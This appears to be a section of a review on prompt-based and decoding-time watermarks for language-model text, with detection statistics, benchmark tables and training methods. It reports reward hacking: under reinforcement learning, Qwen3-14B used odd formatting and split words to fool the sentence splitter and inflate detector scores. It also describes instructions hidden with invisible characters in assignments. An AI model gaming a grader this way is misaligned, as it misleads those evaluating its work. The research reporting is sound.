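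In their 2026 follow-up, Liu and colleagues count each distinct token once, as Zhao and colleagues did for Unigram. For initial letters, they also now take gamma from the model's vocabulary, as the share of 41,547 word-initial tokens that begin with a green letter. This ignores how often people use each word. Words beginning with "t" are far more common in prose than in a dictionary, and counting distinct tokens only partly corrects for that.

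The effect shows in answers that a model wrote without any instruction. Their scores should average 0, but 800 such answers averaged −2.06 for the initial-letter mark, and 1,000 averaged −1.07 for a list of tokens. A theoretical threshold of 2.33 would probably flag far fewer than 1% of these texts and miss some weakly marked ones. For other letters or another kind of writing, unmarked text could instead average above 0, which would produce false accusations.

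The threshold therefore has to be set using unmarked writing of the same kind and similar length as the texts being tested. A conference could score its own reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It could reuse them for every new key, since rescoring them only means counting different words. Setting a threshold for 1% false positives takes at least several hundred texts, and a stricter threshold takes thousands.

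### Detection on unedited text

For the system-prompt test, Liu and colleagues used questions from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit questions that call for multi-sentence explanations. They compared 500 marked answers with 500 answers by Reddit users, each 300 words long. The models were GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025. They also ran PostMark and synonym substitution for comparison.

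| Mark | Model | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | 0.910 | 32.0% |
| Word list in the prompt | o3-mini | 0.995 | 93.0% |
| Initial letters in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | 0.572 | 0.6% |
| Initial letters in the prompt | o3-mini | 0.999 | 99.0% |
| PostMark | GPT-4o-mini | 0.963 | 63.8% |
| PostMark | o3-mini | 0.977 | 80.2% |
| Synonym substitution | None | 0.998 | 99.2% |

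GPT-4o-mini practically ignored the instruction about letters. The detector caught three of its 500 texts, fewer than the five human texts it flagged by mistake. The model did better with the word list, perhaps because it can follow that instruction by including a few dozen words, while it has to consider the letters at every word. When o3-mini followed the instruction, the letters gave the stronger signal. The detector missed five texts with the letters and 35 with the word list.

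Liu and colleagues conclude that the method will improve as models do. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but the improvement from one to the other is too large to be noise, and several models from 2025 also follow the letter instruction well.

PostMark did much worse here than in Chang and colleagues' tests. The table lists it separately for each model, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini did the rewriting, whereas Chang and colleagues used the larger GPT-4o. Synonym substitution needs no such model and was as easy to detect as the best of the prompted marks. On unedited text, then, the reason to use an instruction is that it can mark text that someone else generates, which the rewriting methods cannot do.

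The word-list results are open to doubt because they compare the model's text with human answers. A model's prose may contain more mid-frequency adjectives, adverbs and verbs than a Reddit post, and a random fifth of those words is green. If so, the detector would give the model's text a higher score even if nobody had told the model to favour green words.

The effect could be large. If the restricted vocabulary made up 12% of the words in the human answers and 20% of those in a model's ordinary answers, the human answers would average about 7 green words in 300 and the model's about 12. That difference alone would produce an AUC of about 0.87. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that GPT-4o-mini could have reached its AUC of 0.910 without following the instruction closely. Style is less likely to explain o3-mini's detection rate, since 93% of its texts scored higher than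 99% of the human ones.

Counting only words from the restricted vocabulary would remove most of this effect, since about a fifth of those words should be green whoever wrote the text. Liu and colleagues (2026) instead compared marked and unmarked answers by the same model to the same questions, which isolates the effect of the instruction. A conference still needs human texts to set its threshold, because it must not accuse reviewers who wrote their own reviews.

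### Longer lists and smaller units

Liu and colleagues also tested longer word lists in the prompt, raising the green share of the vocabulary from a fifth to two fifths and three fifths.

| Words in the prompt | Share of the vocabulary | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,171 | 20% | 0.995 | 93.0% |
| 4,342 | 40% | 0.986 | 75.3% |
| 6,514 | 60% | 0.983 | 69.0% |

They attribute the decline to the difficulty of following such a long instruction. This is plausible, because the model has to find suitable words among thousands while composing an answer. But the test changed both the length of the list and the share of green words, and a larger share weakens detection even if the model follows the instruction equally well.

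If 15% of ordinary words are in the restricted vocabulary, an unmarked 300-word text would contain about nine green words with the short list and 27 with the longest. The count also varies more from text to text with the longest list, so a marked text needs about 13 extra green words to pass the 1% threshold, compared with about eight with the short one. A model that added ten listed words to every answer would pass with the short list and usually fail with the long one. A test to separate the two explanations would have to use a larger vocabulary, so that the list could be longer while the green share stayed at a fifth.

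Under either explanation, a short list is better in practice. Even 2,171 words are too many to hide in a paper, so for that use Liu and colleagues first have a model pick the listed words that would suit a review.

They also tried to imitate a decoding-time green list directly. They took the English tokens from the vocabulary of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, put a fifth of them in the prompt and asked for text that used these tokens more often. The AUC was only 0.596, little better than guessing. Many tokens are fragments of words, and a model that writes fluent text cannot necessarily match the tokens it produces to a list. None of the 14 newer models in the 2026 follow-up did well on this task either, and the best detection rate was 12%.

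The gap between whole words and tokens may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Differences in style between people and models could raise the word score but would add little to the token score, because nearly every token in an English answer belongs to the token vocabulary.

Liu and colleagues also considered counting green letters anywhere in a word, not just at the start. They left this variant as a challenge for later models because many models at the time could not reliably count the letters in a single word. Wang and Li's LetterMark favours letters at every position, but it does so with software that controls the sampling step.

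## Spelling a secret string with the first letters of sentences

An acrostic watermark restricts only the first word of each sentence, which must begin with the next letter of the secret string. In a 300-word answer with 15 sentences, it directly restricts 15 words.

Each of those 15 words is stronger evidence of a watermark than a green word, because it is less likely to occur by chance. With a gamma of 0.25, about one token in four is green by chance. If the key's letters are drawn at random from a pool of 20, an unmarked sentence begins with the right letter at most one time in 20 on average.

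Writers have hidden acrostics in their work for centuries, mostly to record a name. In *AcrosticSleuth*, Fedchin, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) describe a program that searches large libraries for acrostics. It found that the first letters of the 14 opening paragraphs of Thomas Hobbes's *The Elements of Law* spell THOMAS OF HOBBES, which, as far as they know, nobody had pointed out before. The main difference between such a signature and a watermark is that a watermark's string can be random, so a reader who lines up the first letters sees no word.

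### Asking for an acrostic

In their 2025 experiments, Liu and colleagues put the secret string in the prompt and asked the model to begin the first sentence with its first letter, the second sentence with its second letter, and so on. If the answer has more sentences than the string has letters, the string repeats. The model may skip a letter that would make a sentence sound unnatural, and the next sentence then takes the following letter. The prompt also tells the model never to reveal the pattern.

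The prompt includes two worked examples. In one, five sentences about coastal conservation begin with "Oceans", "Coastal", "Ecosystem", "Abundant" and "Nurturing", whose first letters spell OCEAN. In the other, the string is BRIGHT and the model leaves out the G. The test strings were random, but Liu and colleagues excluded letters that rarely begin a word, because a model forced to start a sentence with X or Z would have very few words to choose from.

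At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught all 500 answers by o3-mini and 18 of the 500 (3.6%) by GPT-4o-mini. For o3-mini, this detection rate was higher than with either initial letters or the word list. GPT-4o-mini mostly did not follow the instruction, as with initial letters.

One of the marked answers explains why science uses so much Greek. The initials of its 20 sentences are B, B, I, C, W, A, M, G, U, D, G, G, E, A, I, B, N, B, G and I. None begins with T, although "The" and "This" are among the most common first words of English sentences. A few sentences open awkwardly, such as "Gradations in meaning are often encapsulated", but each one makes sense and is relevant to the question.

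### Boosting the right letter during decoding

Someone who controls the sampling step doesn't have to rely on the model's obedience. In their 2026 follow-up, Liu and colleagues treat the string as a queue, with the letter at its head as the current target:

1. Before each token, the software checks whether the text so far ends with a complete sentence. If it does not, the scores stay as they are.
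2. At the start of a new sentence, the software adds delta to the score of every token whose first letter is the target.
3. If the sentence does begin with the target, the next letter in the queue becomes the target.
4. If it does not, the target stays the same for the next sentence. After three misses in a row, the software drops the letter and moves on.

Once the queue is empty, the model writes without bias. Each string has 18 to 20 letters, drawn at random from the alphabet excluding J, K, Q, V, X and Z, which each begin fewer than 1.5% of words.

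The bias is the same as for a green list, except that it applies only at sentence starts and the favoured set changes with the target letter. Liu and colleagues built this version to produce training examples for models that follow the instruction badly. Its 2,906 marked answers had an average z-score of 7.9 and an average perplexity of 3.9, compared with a perplexity of 3.2 for 800 unmarked answers.

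The 2026 prompt also follows the queue rule, so a sentence that starts with the wrong letter delays the rest of the string. Under the 2025 prompt, the missed letter is skipped.

### Two ways to score a match

To test a text, the detector extracts the first letter of each sentence and compares the resulting string with the key. In 2025 Liu and colleagues used the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. A lower number means a better match. In 2026 Liu and colleagues used the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the largest number of letters that appear in both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed, so a higher number means a better match.

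Neither number means much alone, because any two strings of letters resemble each other a little. The detector therefore shuffles the text's own initials many times and scores each shuffled version against the key. If μ is the average of the shuffled scores and σ their standard deviation, an edit distance of d gives

z = (μ − d) / σ,

and a common subsequence of length X gives

z = (X − μ) / σ.

The 2026 detector uses 1,000 shuffles. The 2025 paper uses the same idea but says only that it randomly resamples the initials from the text.

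The five sentences about the coast begin with O, C, E, A and N, which can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Over all 120, the edit distance to OCEAN averages 3.47, with a standard deviation of 0.92. The length of the longest common subsequence shared with OCEAN averages 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

The table gives the scores for the original text and for two rearrangements. In CEANO, an editor has moved the first sentence to the end. In NCEAO, the editor has swapped the first and last sentences.

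| Sentence initials | Edit distance | z from edit distance | Longest common subsequence | z from common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 0 | 3.8 | 5 | 3.1 |
| CEANO | 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.7 |
| NCEAO | 2 | 1.6 | 3 | 0.3 |

Both rearrangements have an edit distance of two from the original string, because moving O to the end takes one deletion and one insertion, and swapping O and N takes two substitutions. The longest common subsequence is CEAN after the first rearrangement but only CEA after the second.

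The two measures also treat extra sentences differently. If an editor inserts a sentence beginning with T after the second one, the initials become OCTEAN. The edit distance rises to 1, but the longest common subsequence is still 5. The common subsequence therefore suits the queue rule, under which a sentence that starts with the wrong letter only adds an initial the detector can skip.

### What shuffling cannot show in a short text

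A random shuffle produces a perfect match once in 120 tries, because one of the 120 possible orders is OCEAN itself. No result from five sentences can be rarer than that under this test. The normal curve therefore greatly overstates the rarity of the perfect match above. Its z of 3.8 by edit distance would correspond to about one text in 12,000, and its z of 3.1 by common subsequence to about one in 1,100.

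The limit depends on how many distinct orders the initials can take. Four different initials have 24, so a shuffle has a 4.2% chance of producing even a perfect four-sentence acrostic, which therefore can't meet a 1% standard. Repeated letters reduce the number of orders. Five sentences beginning with T, T, T, I and A have only 20, and if all five begin with T, every shuffle gives the same initials, so σ is zero and the z-score is undefined. Ten different initials have more than 3.6 million orders, so the limit matters for a short paragraph or a brief review but hardly matters for a 300-word answer.

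The test is weak on short texts because it measures only the order of the sentences' first letters and ignores which letters occur. Five sentences that start with O, C, E, A and N, in any order, are already unusual, since far more sentences begin with T.

A test based on letter frequencies would count this. Fedchin and colleagues calculate the chance of a string in ordinary writing by multiplying together how often each of its letters begins a line. The same calculation works for sentences. Suppose that 3% of human sentences begin with O, 3% with C, 2% with E, 10% with A and 3% with N. The chance of OCEAN is then

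0.03 × 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.03 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 1 in 19 million.

This figure probably overstates the evidence as well. It assumes typical frequencies and independent sentences, but an article about the coast is more likely than most to have sentences beginning with "Oceans", "Coastal" or "Ecosystem". The frequencies also differ between kinds of writing, so the tester needs a collection of human texts of the same kind, as with an initial-letter watermark.

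Shuffling needs no such collection, because each text serves as its own comparison. In the 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues, the 800 unmarked answers averaged −0.09 on the acrostic test, close to the 0 that theory predicts. But unmarked answers averaged well below 0 on the initial-letter and token-list tests.

Comparing the text with random keys instead of shuffled initials would avoid both problems. If the organiser drew five letters independently from a pool of 20, there were 3.2 million equally likely keys. The chance that the key matches the first letters of an honest writer's five sentences is then at most 1 in 3.2 million, whatever the writer's habits or subject. For an imperfect match, the tester can score the same text against many other random keys and see how often one does as well. But the guarantee is an average over keys, so it works best with a fresh key for each document.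 A single fixed key containing many letters that commonly begin sentences would flag too many honest writers.

All these tests assume that the tester chose the string in advance. Literary scholars usually look for any readable word instead, which is much easier to find. Some have argued that Vergil deliberately spelled MARS with the first letters of four lines in the middle of the *Aeneid*, but Fedchin and colleagues found comparable examples in virtually any text of a few hundred lines. A conference that tried thousands of keys on every review would similarly risk mistaking chance matches for watermarks unless it used a stricter threshold.

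### Deciding where a sentence begins

An acrostic detector has to split text into sentences, which is harder than splitting it into words, as a word-list detector does. A full stop does not always end a sentence, so a simple program may split "Dr. Smith" in two and wrongly record the S as the first letter of a sentence. It may also miss the boundary between two bullet points that have no punctuation, and so lose a letter of the key.

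The reviews a conference would want to test often contain headings and lists. In a review with the headings "Summary", "Strengths", "Weaknesses" and "Questions", the program may add S, S, W and Q to the initials, always in that order. This breaks the shuffle test's assumption that all orders of an unmarked text's initials are equally likely. If the key contains those letters in the same order, honest reviews will score a little too high. Removing standard headings before the test would prevent this.

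The prompt can also help. For instructions hidden in papers, Liu and colleagues tell the model to ignore any number or symbol before a sentence when matching the letters. In their 2026 prompt, they ask for plain narrative prose that doesn't visually emphasize the first letters.

A mistake in the splitter also lets a model score well without writing an acrostic. In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, by rewarding it for high detector scores. The detection rate reached 99.4% at 1% false positives, partly because the model used odd formatting and split words to put the target letters where the splitter would mark the start of a sentence. A high score on this test is therefore evidence of a real acrostic only if someone has also looked at the text.

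### A string that repeats

Using the same string in every answer makes the mark easier to notice. A person who receives ten answers whose first five sentences start with B, R, I, G and H, in that order, can spot the pattern without statistics. A short string that repeats within one answer has a similar problem.

Liu and colleagues suggest generating one very long secret string and using a different short piece of it for each answer. The detector then has to be given the right piece or try many of them. If it tries 1,000 pieces, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match is about 1 in 100. A conference can avoid this problem by recording which piece it assigned to each paper. A company that marks every answer from a public chatbot usually can't, because a suspicious text arrives without a record of the conversation it came from.

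### Letting the previous sentence choose the letter

*Stylometric Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Niess and Kern, 2024) describes a decoding-time watermark in which the meaning of each sentence determines the letter that should begin the next one, so no string has to be stored. The language model BART sorts each finished sentence into one of 26 subject categories, and a table assigns each category a letter. For example, a sentence about historical context should be followed by one that begins with C, and a sentence about technological developments by one that begins with G.

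The first sentence carries no mark, since no earlier sentence supplies its letter. To test a text, the detector sorts its sentences with the same classifier, looks up the letter for each, and counts how often the next sentence starts with that letter. Because the letter depends on what a sentence is about, changing a few words usually doesn't change it. Deleting or moving the sentence can still break its link to the next one.

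Niess and Kern add a second mark based on words that evoke a sense or a part of the body. A published collection has ratings for 40,000 English words on 11 such dimensions, including smell, hearing and the hands. The software sorts the previous sentence separately to select one dimension, then slightly favours words that rate highly on it. If the dimension is smell, for example, the model should be more likely to write "smells funny" than "looks funny". The boost for sentence openings is much larger, because Niess and Kern expect the rest of a sentence to adapt easily to its first word.

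That was not always so with Mistral 7B, the small 2023 model they used. One marked answer about motorsport has a sentence that opens "Ving and rallycross are popular forms". In an answer about artificial intelligence, four of the six sentences after the first begin with "GPT-3", presumably because the classifier kept labelling the text as technological developments, the topic whose letter was G. A random string would have varied the letters. A strong boost can produce openings like these in a weak model, and a better model might find more natural ones.

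### Combining the evidence

The detector calculates one probability for each mark and multiplies the two. For the acrostic, it assumes that each of n scored sentences has a 1 in 26 chance of beginning with the right letter, so that k matches have the probability

pₐ = C(n, k) (1/26)ᵏ (25/26)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sentences out of n. For the sense words, it gives each sentence a z-score, adds these up, divides by √n and reads off the probability pₛ from the normal curve. It flags the text if pₐ × pₛ is below 0.05.

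This product understates the probability of a false alarm, because two moderately small numbers multiply to a very small one even when neither is surprising alone. With five scored sentences and an otherwise accurate test, about 11% of unmarked texts would have a product below 0.05.

The assumption about letters can cause more serious errors. The table assigns T to geographical information. Suppose one human sentence in five begins with T, and the watermark calls for T in all five scored sentences of a human-written article. Two or more of them will begin with T about 26% of the time. The formula gives exactly two matches a probability of 1.3%, which is low enough to flag the article regardless of its sense words.

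The measured error rate was lower than these calculations might suggest, partly because the sense words alone flagged no unmarked text. Niess and Kern generated 156 marked and 156 unmarked answers. For answers of more than three sentences, they report false positive and false negative rates of 2%, but these are shares of all answers, marked and unmarked. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of the unmarked answers and caught about 96% of the marked ones.

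They also tested the answers after Google Translate had translated them into Spanish and back into English, which lightly paraphrases them. The detection rates below are recalculated as shares of the marked answers.

| Mark | Detected before translation | Detected after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Sense words only | 13% | 8% |
| Acrostic only | 92% | 42% |
| Both | 96% | 54% |

Nearly all the evidence comes from the acrostic, with a little from the sense words. The watermark survived translation better in longer answers, and only nine of those with more than seven sentences went undetected. The threshold is much looser than the 1% standard in most other experiments, so the rates are not directly comparable.

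Later in 2024, the same two researchers added a green list as a third mark, again by changing token scores during decoding. Their new detector works with any combination of the three. The full ensemble had a detection rate of 98% before paraphrasing and 95% after, while the green list alone fell to 49% after paraphrasing. This is good evidence that combining marks helps, since a rewrite that replaces many green tokens may leave sentence openings and subjects unchanged. It is weaker evidence for acrostics in particular, because the ensemble also has more places to put a signal.

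### An "acrostic" that spells nothing

*Code Acrostic* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark for computer code in which the "acrostic" is a secret list of cue tokens that determines where the software applies an ordinary green list. The watermark has no string of initials.

Lin and colleagues count which tokens follow which in a large collection of text, and put a token on the cue list if what comes after it is hard to predict. While the model generates text, the software favours green tokens only immediately after a cue. The detector scores only those positions, so long stretches of predictable code do not lower the score.

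They designed this to resist a simple attack, in which a user deletes the English comments and explanations that a model often puts around its code. This text holds much of the watermark, and deleting it doesn't affect the program. The test used DeepSeek-Coder-1.3b, a small model, on 164 programming problems. Two earlier methods, SWEET and EWD, also concentrate on unpredictable tokens.

| Watermark | Detected with comments and explanations | Detected in the code alone |
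|---|---|---|
| Code Acrostic | 85.4% | 34.8% |
| Redrawn green list | 24.4% | 17.1% |
| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% |
| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% |

Code Acrostic did best on code alone but still missed about two-thirds of the marked programs. All four methods used the same z-score threshold, but Lin and colleagues do not report how many unmarked programs each one flagged, so part of Code Acrostic's lead could come from a higher false alarm rate. The watermark slightly reduced the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt, from 53.0% to 51.2%, a difference of three problems.

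## How well models follow the instruction, and what it costs in quality

An in-context watermark works only if the model follows an odd instruction about wording and still answers the question well. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published ICWBench, a benchmark that measures both. They gave 14 models 500 questions that call for long answers, once with each of three instructions: to use more tokens from a list, to use more words that begin with certain letters, and to write an acrostic. Every answer had its own key and a limit of 600 tokens. For unmarked text, they used the same models' answers without a watermarking instruction.

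The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate for nine of the models. The last two columns show the quality of the answers written under the initial-letter instruction. The perplexities come from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored relevance, clarity, informativeness and factual correctness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average.

| Model | Token list | Initial letters | Acrostic | Perplexity, initial letters | Judge, initial letters |
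|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 67.6 | 3.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 13.6 | 4.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 7.0 | 4.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 64.2% | 86.4% | 5.5 | 4.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 54.9% | 98.3% | 8.2 | 4.97 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.0% | 0.4% | 82.4% | 7.2 | 4.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 99.2% | 4.4 | 4.91 |
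| Qwen3-14B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 24.5% | 3.5 | 4.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 5.4 | 4.53 |

No model followed the token list well. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest AUC, at 0.658, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest detection rate, at 12.0%. The acrostic was the easiest instruction to follow, with a detection rate above 90% for nine of the 14 models, including GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI that practically ignored the other two instructions. With an acrostic, the model has one clear task at the start of each sentence and can write the rest as usual.

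Detection rates for initial letters ranged from 0.4% to 100%. Larger models did better within the Claude and GPT-5.4 families, but newer models did not always do better than older ones. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 99% in the 2025 experiments, while the newer GPT-5.4 reached only 54.9% in a later test. The two tests used different prompts, scoring and unmarked texts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Claude Opus 4.5 did very well on the later test, so it was not impossibly hard. GPT-5.4 shifted its wording somewhat, with an AUC of 0.933, and its answers had some of the highest judge scores. It may prioritize natural wording over the letter rule. If so, a more capable model will not necessarily produce a stronger watermark.

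### Ignoring the instruction and overdoing it

One of the two failures Liu and colleagues describe is under-following, where the model writes more or less what it would have written anyway. Its quality scores stay high because the text is ordinary. With the initial-letters method, GPT-5.4 nano had a judge score of 4.97 but almost no detectable watermark, so a quality score means little without the detection rate.

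When a model over-follows the instruction, the watermark is strong but the prose gets worse. The perplexity of Gemini 3 Pro's answers rose from 4.33 without an instruction to 67.6 with the letter instruction. Under a second reference model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, the marked answers had a perplexity of 53.5. The judge's average score fell to 3.94, the lowest of any model, with the largest drops in clarity (to 3.57) and informativeness (to 3.60).

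A few odd words cannot raise perplexity this much. The average token is about 16 times less probable at a perplexity of 67.6 than at 4.33. If half the tokens were as predictable as before, the other half would have to be about 240 times less probable.

The wording of the instruction probably contributes, because it calls for fewer words with red letters but gives no target. A model that followed this literally would avoid "the", "to" and "that" whenever T was red, as it is for half of all keys.

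Detection doesn't require such extremes. If an answer contains 200 distinct words and half of them would normally begin with a green letter, 117 green words are enough to pass the theoretical threshold for 1% false positives. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same detection rate as Gemini 3 Pro with about a tenth of the perplexity. A prompt could set a target, such as six green words in ten, if models can keep to one.

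Another way to limit the damage is to restrict the rule to words the writer can choose freely. *PromptMark* (2026) does this for code written by closed models such as Gemini and Claude. Its prompt applies the letter rule only to comments and identifiers, the names of variables and functions. Consistently renaming a variable does not change what the program does, though a badly chosen name makes the code harder to read.

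ICWBench also leaves out long conversations, which matter to a company that puts the instruction in a system prompt. In MMMT-IF (2024), one of the studies reviewed in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), rules accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns and included requirements about the first letter of a sentence. The share of rules that three models followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points on average, so a company could probably recover some of the loss by repeating the watermark instruction.

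### Newer models

Several of the companies whose models were tested in ICWBench have since released newer models, but the available tests of those models use a much simpler mark. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) used invisible characters to hide an instruction in school assignments. A model that followed it would end its answer with a fixed string, "SteganoPrompt-OK-2026". In August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each did so in all six trials.

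GPT-5.6 Sol did not add the string, probably because OpenAI's software removes the invisible characters before the model receives them. Claude Opus 5 read the instruction, did not follow it and told the user about it. This failure differs from the two in ICWBench because the model evidently understood the request. Claude may be less likely to respond this way when an operator gives the instruction openly. Copying a fixed string is far easier than changing the wording of a whole answer, so these trials are weak evidence of how well newer models would balance a letter rule against good prose.

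### Why a list of tokens is harder than a list of words

In 2025, a prompt listing 2,171 whole words gave a detection rate of 93% with o3-mini. The ICWBench list is about eight times as long, with about 17,700 entries, a fifth of the 88,492 English tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary.

Models have trouble following long word lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best models included 68% of them. Kutomanov had the older GPT-4o mini replace certain words with others throughout a meaningless text. It made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules at once.

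These limits are rising quickly. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reports in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that newer models could follow about ten times as many rules in a 2026 rerun of the business-report test.

Length alone probably does not explain the failure, though. A watermark needs only a few dozen more listed items than usual, while 68% of 500 words is already 340. The kind of item also matters. Fewer than half of the English tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary have the usual form for the start of a word, a space followed by a letter. Most of the others are fragments or symbols, which a writer cannot deliberately work into a sentence.

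Even familiar words are ambiguous in such a list, because "walk" with a space before it and "walk" without one are usually different tokens but look the same in print. A model from another company may also divide words differently, so that some of the listed pieces are not in its vocabulary.

Small efforts to follow the instruction are also hard to detect when many listed tokens appear by chance. In an answer with 250 distinct tokens, about 50 will be on the list by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.3, so replacing ten unlisted tokens with listed ones raises the z-score by only 1.6. In the earlier 2025 word list example, an ordinary 300-word answer contained about nine listed words, with a standard deviation of about 3, so ten more raise the count by over three standard deviations. The same effort therefore gives about twice as strong a signal with whole words as with tokens.

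### Training a model to follow the instruction

Liu and colleagues also tried to train two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, to follow the instruction. In reinforcement learning, the detector scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that ignores the instruction has little to learn from this, because it rarely writes a high-scoring answer. Copying a stronger model does not help with token lists either, because no model in the benchmark could follow them.

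The proposed solution uses the model as its own teacher. The first stage uses two copies of the same model. The teacher receives only the question, and software adds a delta of 3 to the scores of the listed tokens, as in an ordinary green-list watermark. For letters, the software boosts tokens that start a word with a green letter, and for acrostics it boosts the right letter at the start of each sentence. The student receives the question and the instruction, with no boost. Training adjusts the student until its next-token probabilities match those of the boosted teacher.

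At position t in an answer, let Δₜ be the boost and let the two sets of probabilities be

Tₜ = softmax(teacher's scores + Δₜ) and Sₜ = softmax(student's scores).

The quantity that training tries to make small, called the loss, is

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL(Tₜ ‖ Sₜ) ], where KL(T ‖ S) = Σᵢ T(i) log(T(i) / S(i)).

Here θ is the student's adjustable weights, i runs over the possible tokens, and E is the average over the training examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are identical. In practice, Liu and colleagues use only the teacher's most probable tokens at each position and rescale both sets of probabilities to sum to 1.

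Suppose "big" and "large" are the only plausible next words, each with probability 0.5, and only "big" is on the list. The boost raises the teacher's probability for "big" to about 0.95. A student that still gives each word 0.5 has a divergence from the teacher of about 0.5 at this position. If training raises the student's probability for "big" to 0.9, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

The training data contained 1,865 to 3,379 marked answers for each instruction. Another 800 to 1,000 answers had no instruction and no boost. On these, the student had to match the teacher's ordinary probabilities, which should keep it from adding a watermark unasked.

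The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each question the student writes a group of answers, and answer i receives its z-score rᵢ as a reward. The method then calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σᵣ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σᵣ its standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive A more likely and those of answers with a negative A less likely, within a limit on the size of each change.

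The detection rate, averaged over the three instructions, rose from 10.0% to 97.4% for Qwen3-14B and from 33.7% to 96.8% for GPT-OSS-20B. Liu and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on Qwen3-14B. The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives.

| Training | Token list | Initial letters | Acrostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 3.6% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on marked answers | 38.2% | 93.9% | 0.6% |
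| Reinforcement learning only | 19.9% | 0.8% | 99.4% |
| Teacher and student only | 82.2% | 92.5% | 84.9% |
| Teacher and student, then reinforcement learning | 94.1% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the student only the sampled token at each position. Training on the teacher's probabilities also shows it which other tokens would have been good choices and how strong the preference should be. This probably explains the large difference on token lists.

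The 99.4% result for reinforcement learning alone is misleading because the model exploited the sentence splitter. On initial letters, reinforcement learning alone did worse than no training.

The reward does not penalise bad writing. The full method avoided the visible cheating, perhaps because the first stage had already taught the model to score well without it. *MarkTune* (2025) trains a model to carry a watermark in its own weights. It rewards the detector's score but, to discourage bad writing, adds a term that keeps the model close to a source of high-quality text.

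The training carried over to new keys, to a reworded instruction and to questions about biomedicine and finance. The lowest AUC in these tests was 0.941, for token lists on biomedical questions.

Detection rates may be lower when marked answers are compared with human writing. On initial letters, 5% of the trained Qwen3-14B's answers had a z-score below 1.75, so a detection rate of 99.6% required a threshold well below the theoretical 2.33. The lower threshold was possible because the model's unmarked answers tend to score below 0. If human writing averages 0, as the theory assumes, the threshold should be 2.33 and the detection rate would be about 91%.

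The method also needs access to the model's weights. A conference cannot retrain the chatbot that a reviewer uses, so it would depend on AI companies adding this skill to their own training. A company willing to do that could also watermark its text directly during decoding. But training the model to follow the instruction would let a conference or school choose its own key and run its own detector.

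### The quality scores from 2025

In the 2025 experiments, Liu and colleagues had gemini-2.0-flash score o3-mini's answers and the human answers from Reddit.

| Text | Relevance | Text quality | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, unmarked | 4.98 | 5.00 | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| o3-mini, acrostic | 4.95 | 4.98 | 4.51 | 4.81 |
| o3-mini, word list | 4.92 | 4.99 | 4.52 | 4.81 |
| o3-mini, invisible spaces | 4.96 | 4.94 | 4.53 | 4.81 |
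| o3-mini, initial letters | 4.53 | 4.61 | 3.71 | 4.28 |
| Human | 4.32 | 4.44 | 3.95 | 4.24 |
| o3-mini, PostMark | 2.65 | 3.85 | 2.49 | 3.00 |

The initial-letter mark lowers quality more than the other three prompted marks, as one would expect, because it restricts the choice of every word. One marked answer, about forced labour after the American Civil War, contains the clause "American owners attempted alternate avenues to prolong forced labor" and later describes "humanist groups" campaigning for reform. The meaning is mostly clear, but a careful reader would notice the strained vocabulary.

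The word list and the acrostic each appear to lower the judge's quality score by only 0.18 points, almost all of it in clarity. But the invisible spaces lower it by the same amount, even though readers can't see them. Perhaps these characters, which the judge does receive, made the text harder for it to process, or the instruction changed o3-mini's style in some other way. A drop of this size is therefore not good evidence that the word list or the acrostic made the prose worse for people.

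### What the quality measures can miss

Judges give most answers close to full marks, so their scores cannot separate good prose from slightly worse prose. In ICWBench, 12 of the 14 untrained models averaged between 4.6 and 5.0 on initial letters.

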